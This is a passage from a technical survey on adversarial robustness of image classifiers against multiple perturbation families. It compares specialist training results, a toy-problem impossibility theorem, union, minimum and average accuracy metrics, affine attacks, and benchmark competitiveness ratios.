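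The choice of training frequencies also affects natural accuracy. The team built training perturbations from a low-frequency part with weight λ and a high-frequency part with weight 1 − λ, and trained ten networks with different values of λ. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally raised robust accuracy and lowered natural accuracy, although robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first as λ increased, then dropped sharply because the network still had to be protected against high-frequency perturbations.

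None of these attacks searches the DCT l-infinity family, but the results suggest why it is easier to resist. If a classifier's gradient is concentrated in a limited range of frequencies but spread over most pixels, ‖Og‖₁ will tend to be smaller than ‖g‖₁, and a DCT attack of the same radius will raise the loss less. Pixel training would strengthen this effect on CIFAR-10 by moving the sensitivity towards low frequencies, which would give the pixel specialist some DCT robustness. DCT training has no obvious similar benefit for pixel robustness, because an object in a photograph covers many pixels and a classifier can hardly rely on just a few.

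This explanation is conjecture, since Awasthi and colleagues do not discuss the asymmetry. Computing the two sums for both trained specialists would test it. If ‖Og‖₁ were not smaller, a weak DCT attack would become the more likely explanation.

### Specialists in the three norms

Maini and colleagues trained a specialist CIFAR-10 classifier for each pixel norm and attacked all three classifiers in every norm. They used the first 1,000 test images, and each robust accuracy in the table combines all their attacks in one norm.

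| CIFAR-10, trained against | Natural accuracy | l-infinity, radius 0.03 | l2, radius 0.5 | l1, radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
| l2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
| l1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

The l-infinity specialist is almost as robust to l2 attacks as the l2 specialist, with 57.3% accuracy compared with 61.6%. This is probably because of the radii. An l2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 0.009, well within the l-infinity limit of 0.03. But l-infinity perturbations can have an l2 norm of up to 1.66, more than three times the radius the l2 specialist was trained on, and its accuracy drops to 28.3% under l-infinity attacks. The l2 specialist would look more versatile if the l-infinity test radius were smaller.

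The l-infinity specialist does much worse against l1 attacks, which can change a few values by far more than 0.03. The l2 specialist, which was trained on both concentrated and spread-out changes, keeps 46.6% accuracy against l1 attacks. Despite its greater l1 robustness, it also has the highest accuracy on unperturbed images.

The network trained on l1 attacks never became robust to l1 attacks in general, so its row is not evidence that l1 robustness does not help against attacks in other norms. Its accuracy is 69.1% against the l1 PGD used in its training, but only 8.4% against the pointwise attack. Several gradient attacks in other norms also defeat it almost completely, so masked gradients are not the whole explanation. Even Gaussian noise within the l2 radius lowers its accuracy from 73.3% to 62.3%, while the other two specialists lose about one point or less.

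Tramèr and Boneh show that l1 adversarial training can work on CIFAR-10. Their model trained only on l1 attacks, using SLIDE at a radius of 7.84, has 66.2% accuracy against all their l1 attacks and 84.7% against the pointwise attack alone. It also has 53.4% accuracy against l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255, compared with 71.0% for their model trained only on l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity model's robustness transfers much less well, with only 16.4% accuracy against l1 attacks. The two models have similar accuracy on unperturbed images, at 90.8% for the l1 model and 92.0% for the l-infinity model.

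Several differences could explain why one team's l1 training failed and the other's succeeded. Maini and colleagues used a larger radius and a smaller network, and the number of values that their training attack changed at each step varied much less than in SLIDE. This narrow range is a plausible cause because Tramèr and Boneh saw overfitting when the number was constant, but neither paper tests its effect separately. The 66.2% may be too high, since Croce and Hein later developed stronger l1 attacks.

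Cross-family results are especially sensitive to the choice of attack. When Maini and colleagues ran their own l-infinity PGD, the l2 specialist kept 48.4% accuracy, close to the l-infinity specialist's 50.3%. A PGD implementation from Foolbox, a public library of attacks, lowered the l2 specialist to 28.5%, so the first attack alone would have overstated how well l2 training protects against l-infinity. The Foolbox attack was weaker than the original against the l-infinity specialist, which kept 52.3%. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, because they report 50.7% for the l-infinity specialist under all l-infinity attacks together, which is higher than the 50.3% under one of them.

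Awasthi and colleagues attacked the pixel and DCT specialists only with PGD, so either cross-basis figure could also be too high. The pixel specialist's 27.30% against DCT attacks could fall further than the DCT specialist's 11.80% against pixel attacks, so a stronger DCT attack could narrow the gap between them.

On MNIST, robustness transfers even less from l-infinity to the other norms. The results of Maini and colleagues are as follows.

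| MNIST, trained against | Natural accuracy | l-infinity, radius 0.3 | l2, radius 2 | l1, radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| l2 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 |
| l1 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 |

Here l1 training worked, and the models trained against l1 and l2 attacks each keep a substantial part of their robustness under attacks in the other norm. Neither is meaningfully robust to l-infinity attacks. An l-infinity perturbation of radius 0.3 can have an l2 norm of 8.4, more than four times the l2 training radius.

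Tramèr and Boneh include the baseline that the comparison between bases lacks. Their ordinary MNIST network has 8.5% accuracy against l2 attacks and 12.4% against l1 attacks, while their network trained only against l-infinity has 11.3% and 12.1%. Training against l-infinity therefore gave almost no protection in the other two norms, although it raised l-infinity accuracy from 0.0% to 91.1%. The threshold filters described earlier explain this, since a few large changes get past them.

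CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are small, and each cross-test above uses one radius per norm. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained networks on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They tested the networks against 32 attacks, which covered five types of perturbation at various sizes. The types include the three pixel norms and an l-infinity limit on JPEG coefficients.

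The grid showed that robustness to one perturbation type does not always carry over to another, and that training against one type can even reduce robustness to another. Kang and colleagues also concluded that evaluators need to test a wide range of perturbation sizes to judge whether robustness transfers. At a single size, two models trained against different types might do equally well because the attack is too weak to separate them, or equally badly because it is too strong.

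The JPEG attack resembles the DCT l-infinity family but allows different perturbations. JPEG works in blocks and divides each coefficient by a step that is generally larger for finer waves, so an equal limit on the divided coefficients permits larger changes to fine waves. Results for one therefore cannot replace results for the other.

### A toy problem in which two norms conflict

Poor transfer could be a fault of specialist training, which a better method would correct, or a conflict built into the task. Tramèr and Boneh studied an artificial problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues had introduced the problem to study the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features:

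$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0,\\-y&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\ldots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The feature x₀ is strong because it alone gives the right label with probability p₀. Each of the other features is weak, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted only slightly towards the label. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the sum of thousands predicts the label reliably.

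Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.977, so η = 0.02. One classifier returns the sign of x₀, and another returns the sign of the sum of the weak features. When the label is +1, that sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. An l-infinity attack of radius 2η = 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04 and the sum by 400, which makes the mean −200. An l1 attack of radius 2 can lower the sum by only 2, but it can turn x₀ from +1 into −1.

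| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, radius 0.04 | l1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Each classifier resists one attack and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove in Theorem 1 that, for an l-infinity radius of 2η and an l1 radius of 2, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2.

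The proof needs only one perturbation from each family. The l-infinity perturbation shifts every weak feature by −2yη, which gives the weak features the opposite label's distribution. The l1 perturbation shifts the strong feature x₀ by −2x₀, which gives it the opposite label's distribution too.

After the l-infinity perturbation, an input with the label +1 therefore has a strong feature distributed as for +1 and weak features distributed as for −1. An input with the label −1 has exactly the same distribution after the l1 perturbation. A classifier receives only the features, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, although they require different answers.

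Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from +1 and the weak ones from −1. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. After the l-infinity perturbation, it is right with probability a on inputs labelled +1 and 1 − b on inputs labelled −1. After the l1 perturbation, these probabilities are b and 1 − a. Since the labels are equally common, the two accuracies are

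$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+a-b),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+b-a),\qquad A_\infty+A_1=1.$$

The average accuracy against these two perturbations is exactly 1/2. An attacker who can choose any perturbation in either ball does at least as well, so the average error is at least 1/2. A classifier that always outputs +1 has an average error of 1/2.

The same conflict appears in the weights w of a linear classifier, which adds up the weighted features. An l-infinity attack of radius ε can change the total by up to ε‖w‖₁, and an l1 attack by up to ε times the largest absolute weight. Relying on a few features therefore protects against l-infinity attacks, while relying a little on many protects against l1 attacks. The theorem extends this conflict to every possible classifier for the toy problem. It also covers other pairs of norms lp and lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2, which excludes l2 because the formula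 would pair it with itself.

Tramèr and Boneh do not apply the theorem to the DCT, but the proof also works for two bases. Suppose the strong feature is the flat coefficient of a 32×32 channel, equal to 0.96 or −0.96, and the other 1,023 coefficients are weak features with means of ±0.03. Brightening or darkening every pixel by 0.06 changes the flat coefficient by 1.92, which reverses its sign, and leaves the others unchanged. Changing each of the other coefficients by 0.06 reverses their means without changing the flat one. No classifier can then have an error below 1/2 when averaged over pixel l-infinity and DCT l-infinity attacks of radius 0.06. A classifier can still resist either attack alone. The DCT attack cannot change the sign of the flat coefficient, and a classifier that adds up the other coefficients keeps at least 72% accuracy against the pixel attack.

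Tramèr and Boneh also find a nearly complete conflict between robustness to l-infinity attacks and robustness to small rotations or translations. They arrange the features in a grid, so that moving the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. With at least 200 weak features and 49 possible positions for the strong one, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against l-infinity attacks, and another can do the same against rotations and translations. They estimate numerically that no single classifier can get its average error across the two types of attack below about 42.5%.

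These results prove that two perturbation types can conflict, but not that they do on photographs. The toy distribution splits its information about the label between one strong feature that a small l1 change can reverse and many weak features that a small l-infinity change can reverse. If other evidence about the label survived both changes, the two cases in the proof would no longer look identical. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current networks may learn superficial patterns with similar properties.

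The conflict also depends on the radii. With α = 2, p₀ ≈ 0.977 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the l-infinity radius from 2η to 1.5η and raise the l1 radius from 2 to 3. The classifier

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

then has an error of at most 35% even when the attacker may choose the norm separately for each input. The inner sign function limits the damage from l1, because the strong feature can contribute only 3 or −3, however far the attacker moves it.

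For an input with the label +1 and a correct strong feature, let X be the contribution of the weak features, which has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The l-infinity attack lowers X by 6, so the answer stays correct if 3 + X − 6 > 0, or X > 3. The l1 attack uses 2 of its 3 units to reverse the strong feature and the remaining unit to change a weak one, so the answer stays correct if X > 3 + 2/√d. These conditions are almost the same, so an input that survives one attack usually survives the other. With 200 weak features, about 65% of all inputs survive both.

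At the published radii, the conflict between l1 and l-infinity robustness is also far from complete in real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only against l1 attacks has an average error of about 40% over l1 and l-infinity attacks, and networks trained against both do slightly better. Stronger attacks would probably raise those errors, but a classifier that gave every image the same label would have an error of 90%.

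## Summarising the results by average, minimum and union accuracy

Testing a classifier against six attack families gives six robust accuracies. To rank classifiers, evaluators usually reduce these to one number, which may be the average, the minimum or the union accuracy. Each measure corresponds to an attacker with a different amount of choice, and the three measures can rank the same classifiers differently.

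Suppose there are n test images and k attack families. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the classifier still labels image i correctly after the attack from family j, and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy against family j is then

$$A_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ij},$$

and the three summaries are

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_j,\qquad A_{\min}=\min_j A_j,\qquad A_{\text{union}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j c_{ij}.$$

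Average accuracy is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the k attack families uniformly at random. If a defender knows how often each attack occurs in practice, weighting the average by those frequencies gives a better estimate. Minimum accuracy is the accuracy against an attacker who knows which family works best against the classifier overall and uses it on every image. Union accuracy is the accuracy against an attacker who picks the most effective family for each image.

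Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows the trade-off between families most clearly, but that the union is more natural for security. Without any additional access, a white-box attacker can run all six attacks on a private copy of the network and, for each image, submit whichever altered version works. Maini and colleagues also rank their classifiers by union accuracy, because it is otherwise hard to compare classifiers that balance the norms differently. Awasthi and colleagues report the minimum and the union, and their training method targets the minimum.

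### A ten-image example

The table gives made-up results for ten images and three families. A 1 means the image survives the attack, and a 0 means it does not.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel l-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Pixel l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
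| DCT l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The average accuracy is 70%, the minimum is 60% and the union accuracy is 30%. Only images 1, 2 and 3 survive every attack.

The three summaries always satisfy A_union ≤ A_min ≤ A_avg. For any image i and any family j, the smallest of the values cᵢ₁, …, cᵢₖ is at most cᵢⱼ. Averaging over the images gives A_union ≤ Aⱼ for every family, including the one with the lowest accuracy, so A_union ≤ A_min. The mean of the family accuracies is never below the smallest, so A_min ≤ A_avg.

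There is also a lower bound on the union accuracy. If an image survives every attack, it adds nothing to the union error or to the error of any family. If it fails at least one, it adds one failure to the union error and at least one to the sum of the separate errors. The union error is therefore at most that sum, which gives

$$A_{\text{union}}\ge 1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-A_j).$$

In the example, the errors are 40%, 30% and 20%, so the union accuracy is at least 10%. It would be exactly 10% if no image failed more than one attack. If every image that failed an l1 attack had also failed the l-infinity attack, the union accuracy would be 60%. The three robust accuracies are the same in both cases.

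Natural accuracy can improve the lower bound, provided that the evaluator counts originally misclassified images as failures in every family. Those images otherwise enter the sum k times. If N is the natural accuracy, the same argument applied only to the originally correct images gives

$$A_{\text{union}}\ge N-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(N-A_j).$$

If image 10 was the only one misclassified before any attack, N is 90% and the bound rises to 90 − (30 + 20 + 10) = 30%, which is the actual union accuracy.

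For published results, even the improved bound is usually too loose to help. One network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 against both l-infinity and l1 attacks has a natural accuracy of 91.2% and robust accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5%. Its union accuracy must be between 37.0% and 62.5%, and they measured 61.1%. With six families, the lower bound typically falls below zero. A reader cannot work out the union accuracy from a table of separate accuracies, so the evaluator has to record the outcome of every attack on every image.

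An evaluator who wants only the union accuracy can save time by dropping each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it. Suppose a 40-step pixel l-infinity attack leaves 30% of 10,000 images correctly labelled. Running the other five attacks of Awasthi and colleagues on those 3,000 images takes at most 960,000 gradient calculations. Including the first attack, the total is at most 1.36 million, compared with 3.6 million for running all six attacks on every image. However, the evaluator no longer learns the accuracy against each family.

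### Two classifiers with the same average

The choice of summary matters for two of the classifiers that Awasthi and colleagues trained against all six families on CIFAR-10. Model A uses the round-robin method, which cycles through the families in a fixed order. Model B uses the multiplicative-weights method and averages the parameters of the last three checkpoints. All figures are percentages from the attacks without restarts.

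| CIFAR-10 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel l-infinity | 29.99 | 39.13 |
| Pixel l2 | 71.92 | 71.27 |
| Pixel l1 | 53.45 | 46.90 |
| DCT l-infinity | 45.63 | 42.27 |
| DCT l2 | 72.01 | 71.24 |
| DCT l1 | 41.44 | 42.96 |
| Average accuracy | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Minimum accuracy | 29.99 | 39.13 |
| Union accuracy | 29.70 | 36.18 |
| Natural accuracy | 81.80 | 80.66 |

The averages differ by 0.1 points, but model B leads by 9.1 points on the minimum and by 6.5 points on the union, or about 650 test images. Model A is 6.6 points better against pixel l1 and 3.4 points better against DCT l-infinity, and together these advantages slightly outweigh its 9.1-point deficit against pixel l-infinity. They don't help against an attacker who can use pixel l-infinity. The reported spreads of the two union accuracies are 1.42 and 1.89 points, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain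 the union gap.

The averages also depend on which redundant families the evaluator includes. The l2 ball appears twice in the table and, at these radii, lies inside both l1 balls. Averaging over only the other four families lowers both figures by almost ten points, to 42.6% for model A and 42.8% for model B, and reverses their order, though the gap between the models is too small to be meaningful with either average. Adding a redundant family cannot change the true minimum or union accuracy, because every perturbation in it already belongs to another family.

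Average and union accuracy can also rank models very differently. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their three MNIST specialists in all three pixel norms. The l2 specialist has the highest average accuracy, at 46.7%, followed by the l1 specialist at 43.0% and the l-infinity specialist at 38.2%. The l-infinity specialist has the highest union accuracy, at 6.8%, followed by the l2 specialist at 0.4% and the l1 specialist at 0.0%. An attacker who can choose the norm defeats all three almost completely, even though an average near 45% might suggest partial protection.

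The three summaries sometimes rank classifiers the same way. On Tiny ImageNet, the multiplicative-weights classifier of Awasthi and colleagues beats the round-robin one on average accuracy (19.2% to 17.9%), minimum accuracy (14.97% to 12.54%) and union accuracy (14.20% to 12.10%).

### When families fail on different images

The gap between minimum and union accuracy is the share of images that survive the most damaging attack family but fail against another. For model A on CIFAR-10 the gap is 0.3 points, so almost every image that survives the pixel l-infinity attack also survives the other five. For model B the gap is 3.0 points.

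These are small gaps for six attacks. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another on the images model B originally gets right, its union accuracy would be about 5%, far below the measured 36.18%. The attacks therefore succeed largely on the same images. Tramèr and Boneh drew a similar conclusion from their own classifiers, whose average and union errors were close. For most images, those classifiers resisted either every perturbation type or none, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

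On MNIST the failures overlap much less. The multiplicative-weights classifier has a minimum accuracy of 57.57% and a union accuracy of 35.87%, so more than a fifth of the test images are classified correctly under the most damaging family but misclassified under another. The same multiplication gives about 21% for unrelated failures, so the union accuracy is roughly midway between that value and the minimum. These estimates are rough because they use averages over training runs, and the MNIST runs vary widely.

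Part of the MNIST gap may come from weak attacks. As the containment check on the round-robin classifiers showed, an l-infinity attack can miss perturbations inside its ball that an l1 attack finds. The union accuracy then includes the l1 attack's success, but the measured l-infinity accuracy is too high, and the minimum may be too. However, adding 20 restarts widens the gap to 25.2 points, lowering the minimum to 53.29% and the union to 28.09%.

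Families that differ more in kind can produce a large gap on CIFAR-10 too. Awasthi and colleagues, in a supplementary experiment, used multiplicative weights to train a classifier against pixel l-infinity, pixel l2 and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its accuracies against the three are 38.43%, 41.08% and 33.85%, and its union accuracy is 21.04%. Only about a fifth of the images withstand all three attacks, though a reader who saw only the separate accuracies might expect about a third.

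### Minimum accuracy over several training runs

Training the same classifier twice gives slightly different networks, so researchers often repeat the training and report means. Awasthi and colleagues report some minima that are lower than the mean accuracy for every family, so they appear to take the minimum within each run and then average these minima. The MNIST classifier just described has a minimum accuracy of 57.57%, while its lowest family mean is 60.32%, for DCT l-infinity. For the greedy method on CIFAR-10, which always trains next on the family with the highest validation loss, the minimum is 34.62% and the lowest family mean is 36.03%.

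This happens when the most damaging family changes from run to run. Suppose that one run scores 30% against family P and 50% against family Q, and another scores 50% against P and 30% against Q. Both family means are 40%, but each run has a minimum of 30%, so the mean of the minima is 30%. If Aⱼᵣ is the accuracy against family j in run r, and there are R runs, then

$$\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\min_j A_{jr}\;\le\;\min_j\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{jr}.$$

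The proof is the same as for A_union ≤ A_min, with runs in place of images. The two sides are equal only if one family has or ties for the lowest accuracy in every run. For models A and B on CIFAR-10, the reported minimum equals the mean pixel l-infinity accuracy to two decimal places, so pixel l-infinity must have been the most damaging family in every run, apart from any differences too small to show after rounding.

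The mean of the minima is the better figure for someone who will train and deploy a single network, because an attacker can examine that network before choosing an attack family. Taking the minimum of the published means instead would overstate the MNIST result by 2.75 points. Average accuracy is the same whether we average over families or runs first.

### How families and radii determine the union

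Adding a family can lower the union accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A classifier tested against two families will therefore tend to have a higher union accuracy than one tested against six, even if it is no more robust. Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% and model B's 36.18% are both union accuracies on CIFAR-10, but the first covers two pixel families with an l-infinity radius of about 0.016, and the second covers six families with an l-infinity radius of 0.06 in both bases. The gap between the two figures does not measure any difference between the classifiers.

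A single family can also account for almost all of the union error. The CIFAR-10 l-infinity specialist of Maini and colleagues has an l1 accuracy of 16.0% and a union accuracy of 15.6%. Their l2 specialist has an l-infinity accuracy of 28.3% and a union accuracy of 27.5%. In both cases, the other two families add less than one percentage point to the union error.

If that family has a very large radius, union accuracy no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of an attack so strong that even the best classifier does no better than guessing. On a ten-class dataset, every classifier's union accuracy would then be about 10% or lower, however well it resisted the other attacks.

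Models A and B show a milder version of this problem. Their union accuracies depend mainly on pixel l-infinity at a radius of 0.06, twice the value that Awasthi and colleagues give as the accepted limit for invisible changes. A radius of 0.03 would raise both pixel l-infinity accuracies. The most damaging family might then be DCT l1 for model A, at 41.44%, and DCT l-infinity for model B, at 42.27%. Much of model B's lead could disappear. Nobody has published that test, so this is a guess based on the other rows of the table.

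Union accuracy is still a reasonable measure when the chosen families and radii describe a real threat, because a classifier should score low if attackers can use a perturbation that defeats it. But evaluators often choose radii by convention. To reduce this problem, they can publish each separate accuracy next to the union and measure the union at several sets of radii. They can also train a specialist against each family to see whether any classifier can do well at that radius.

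Tramèr and Boneh used their specialists to set such a reference point. If one classifier matched every specialist, its average accuracy would equal the mean of the specialists' accuracies. Its union accuracy could be as high as the lowest of them if the failures overlapped as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity and l1 specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so the targets are 68.6% for the average and 66.2% for the union. Tramèr and Boneh's best joint classifier reached 64.1% and 61.1%, which are 4.5 and 5.1 points below those targets.

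The overlap matters because a classifier can have the best average accuracy without having the best union accuracy. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a classifier could check for these areas, sending rotated images to a model specialised for rotations and all others to a model specialised for l-infinity attacks. It would match the relevant model's accuracy against each attack, so its average would be optimal. But the two models may fail on different images, and an attacker who can choose the attack for each image could exploit the failures of both.

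Adding an attack can lower union accuracy without exposing a new weakness, because the attack may find perturbations that earlier attacks missed within a family already on the list. The evaluator has to check for this.

### Perturbations that mix families

The union attacker must use one family per image and cannot combine, say, a weak l-infinity perturbation with a small rotation. Tramèr and Boneh introduced affine attacks to measure what that restriction leaves out. An affine attack divides its budget between two perturbation sets S₁ and S₂. For additive perturbations, it searches

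$$S_{\text{affine}}=\big\{r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in\beta S_1,\ r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\ 0\le\beta\le1\big\},$$

where βS₁ is the first set shrunk by the factor β. With β = 1/2 and their CIFAR-10 radii of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 for l1, the attacker could change every value by 2/255 and then turn three values from black to white. The three large changes break the l-infinity limit, and the small changes alone have an l1 norm of about 24, three times the l1 limit. The combined perturbation therefore belongs to neither family.

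To combine l-infinity and l1 perturbations, their attack updates each in turn. To combine l-infinity perturbations with rotations and translations, it picks random rotations of up to 30β degrees and translations of up to 3β pixels, runs an l-infinity attack of radius (1 − β)ε on each transformed image, and keeps the most damaging result. They used 1,000 test images to test classifiers trained on the worst perturbation of each training image.

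| Dataset and families | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotations or translations | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotations or translations | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Mixing in rotations does far more damage than mixing the two norms. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a linear classifier, mixing two norm-limited perturbations gives the attacker nothing. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b and outputs its sign. A mixture of r₁ from S₁ and r₂ from S₂ changes the score by

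$$w\cdot\big(\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2\big)=\beta\,(w\cdot r_1)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot r_2),$$

which always lies between the changes from r₁ and r₂ alone. If the best l-infinity perturbation lowers the score by 4 and the best l1 perturbation lowers it by 3, an equal mixture lowers it by 3.5. The attacker does better by putting the whole budget into l-infinity.

The proof also covers classifiers that are linear throughout both balls around an image. Neural networks are often close to linear near real images, and Tramèr and Boneh treat the drop from 61.1% to 58.0% as consistent with the theorem, though it means that 31 more of the 1,000 images were misclassified. The network may not be linear enough over the whole region, or the affine attack may have found perturbations inside one of the original balls that the separate attacks had missed. Either explanation fits the published figures.

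Nonlinear classifiers can be much more vulnerable to mixtures. In the toy problem of Tramèr and Boneh, the nonlinear classifier described earlier has a union error of at most 35% for an l-infinity radius of 1.5η and an l1 radius of 3. An affine attacker with β = 2/3 has an l-infinity budget of η and an l1 budget of 1. The l1 part moves the strong feature from 1 or −1 to 0, and the l-infinity part moves the mean of every weak feature to 0. The altered input then has the same distribution for both labels, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

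The linear argument fails for rotations, because moving a picture does not add a fixed perturbation to it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on a version of the toy problem the affine attack is strictly stronger than the union, even against linear classifiers whose weights are all positive and largest for the strong feature. A very small movement may be enough to shift the strong feature to the position where it does the most harm. Moving the picture further would not help the attacker, who can use the rest of the budget for l-infinity changes.

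An evaluator can add the mixed set to the list of families and compute the union as before, which requires running the attack for several values of β. But real attackers need not divide a budget and could apply each perturbation at full strength. CARBEN, a 2022 benchmark by Hsiung and colleagues, applies a sequence of changes to each image and searches for the most damaging order. The changes are an l-infinity perturbation, a rotation, and shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Dai and colleagues found that all of these changes except the l-infinity perturbation were much weaker than attacks that move or recolour pixels individually, so they doubt that CARBEN's results reflect robustness to multiple attacks.

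### Scores relative to specialist models

Dai and colleagues reviewed how papers on multiple attacks reported their results. Most gave the accuracy for each attack at one strength, and many added union or average accuracy. Both summaries mix a classifier's quality with the difficulty of the attacks, so the team proposed dividing each accuracy by the best one achievable against the same attack. If Aⱼ* is that best accuracy, their two competitiveness ratios are

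$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{A_j}{A_j^*},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\,\min_j\frac{A_j}{A_j^*}.$$

The exact value of Aⱼ* is unknown, so the team estimated it by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, against each attack alone and averaging over three runs. A larger network can therefore score above 100 on an attack if it outperforms the ResNet-18 trained against that attack.

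The specialists of Awasthi and colleagues allow the ratios to be calculated for two of the six families, assuming the same radii as in the main experiment. Their robust accuracies are 44.02% for pixel l-infinity and 51.92% for DCT l-infinity. Model A scores 68 for pixel l-infinity and 88 for DCT l-infinity, and model B scores 89 and 81. Model B still has the better minimum, but its weaker family is now DCT l-infinity, even though its accuracy there is 3.1 points higher than against pixel l-infinity. The DCT attack is easier to resist at this radius, so a classifier needs a higher accuracy against it to match the specialist.

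MultiRobustBench applies the ratios to 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. Besides the three pixel norms, the types include recolouring, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortion, two limits on JPEG coefficients, and a limit on LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's internal features. For most attacks, MultiRobustBench searched for the smallest perturbation size that fooled the classifier on each image, so one set of searches gives the robust accuracy at all 20 strengths.

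The highest average-case score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so even the classifier with the best worst-case score must have less than 4% accuracy against at least one attack. Random guessing would give 10%. The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average-case score and had the lowest natural accuracies of the 16.

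Two changes to training also affected the average-case and worst-case scores differently, and both would have looked like clear improvements from the average alone. For classifiers trained against LPIPS attacks, Dai and colleagues found that longer training generally raised the average-case score and lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average-case score to 69.14, above every classifier on the leaderboard, but barely changed the worst-case score. Elastic distortion largely explained both worst-case results.

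The ratios solve only part of the problem with union accuracy. CR_worst is still a rescaled minimum, because it depends on a single attack and assumes the attacker uses it on the whole test set. It therefore misses failures that different families cause on different images. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy also makes the score unreliable when that accuracy is low. A classifier with 1% accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has 2%, though neither offers useful protection, and a different result on a few test images could change the score substantially.

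Kang and colleagues had proposed a related score in 2019, which they called UAR. As Dai and colleagues define it, UAR adds up the classifier's accuracies over all strengths of one attack type and divides by the sum of the best achievable accuracies:

$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{\varepsilon}A(\varepsilon)}{\sum_{\varepsilon}A^*(\varepsilon)}.$$

The mean of this score over all attack types is called mUAR. Suppose the specialists reach 80% accuracy at a small radius and 10% at a large one, and a classifier reaches 60% and 1%. Its UAR is 100 × 61/90, or about 68, whereas the mean of the two ratios is (75 + 10)/2, or 42.5. UAR therefore gives little weight to radii at which even specialists do badly. This makes the score less sensitive to unstable ratios, but it also makes a collapse at a large radius harder to see.

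Dai and colleagues object that mUAR can still be biased by the difficulty of each attack type, because it weights the types equally. The objection is weak, since UAR already divides by the accuracy achievable against each type, and their own average also weights the types equally by including the same number of attacks from each. The two scores actually differ in how they combine attack strengths within a type. When Dai and colleagues also divided the mean accuracy over all 180 attacks by the specialists' mean, the top three classifiers kept their order.

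Their other measure, the stability constant, tests whether accuracy drops suddenly when an attack differs slightly from those used in training. It compares each training attack P with every other attack Q of similar difficulty, where difficulty s is the error of the specialist for that attack, and takes

$$L=\max_{P,Q}\frac{|A_P-A_Q|}{|s_P-s_Q|}.$$

On the leaderboard, "similar" means that the specialists' errors differ by at most three percentage points. Lower values are better, but the ratio can become very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. If a classifier's accuracy differs by 40 points between two attacks and the specialists' errors differ by 0.02 points, the ratio is 2,000. The published values range from 1.75 to 5,823. The team recommends comparing values only between classifiers trained against the same attacks, because the training attacks determine which pairs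 enter the formula.

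## Training on the worst perturbation of each image

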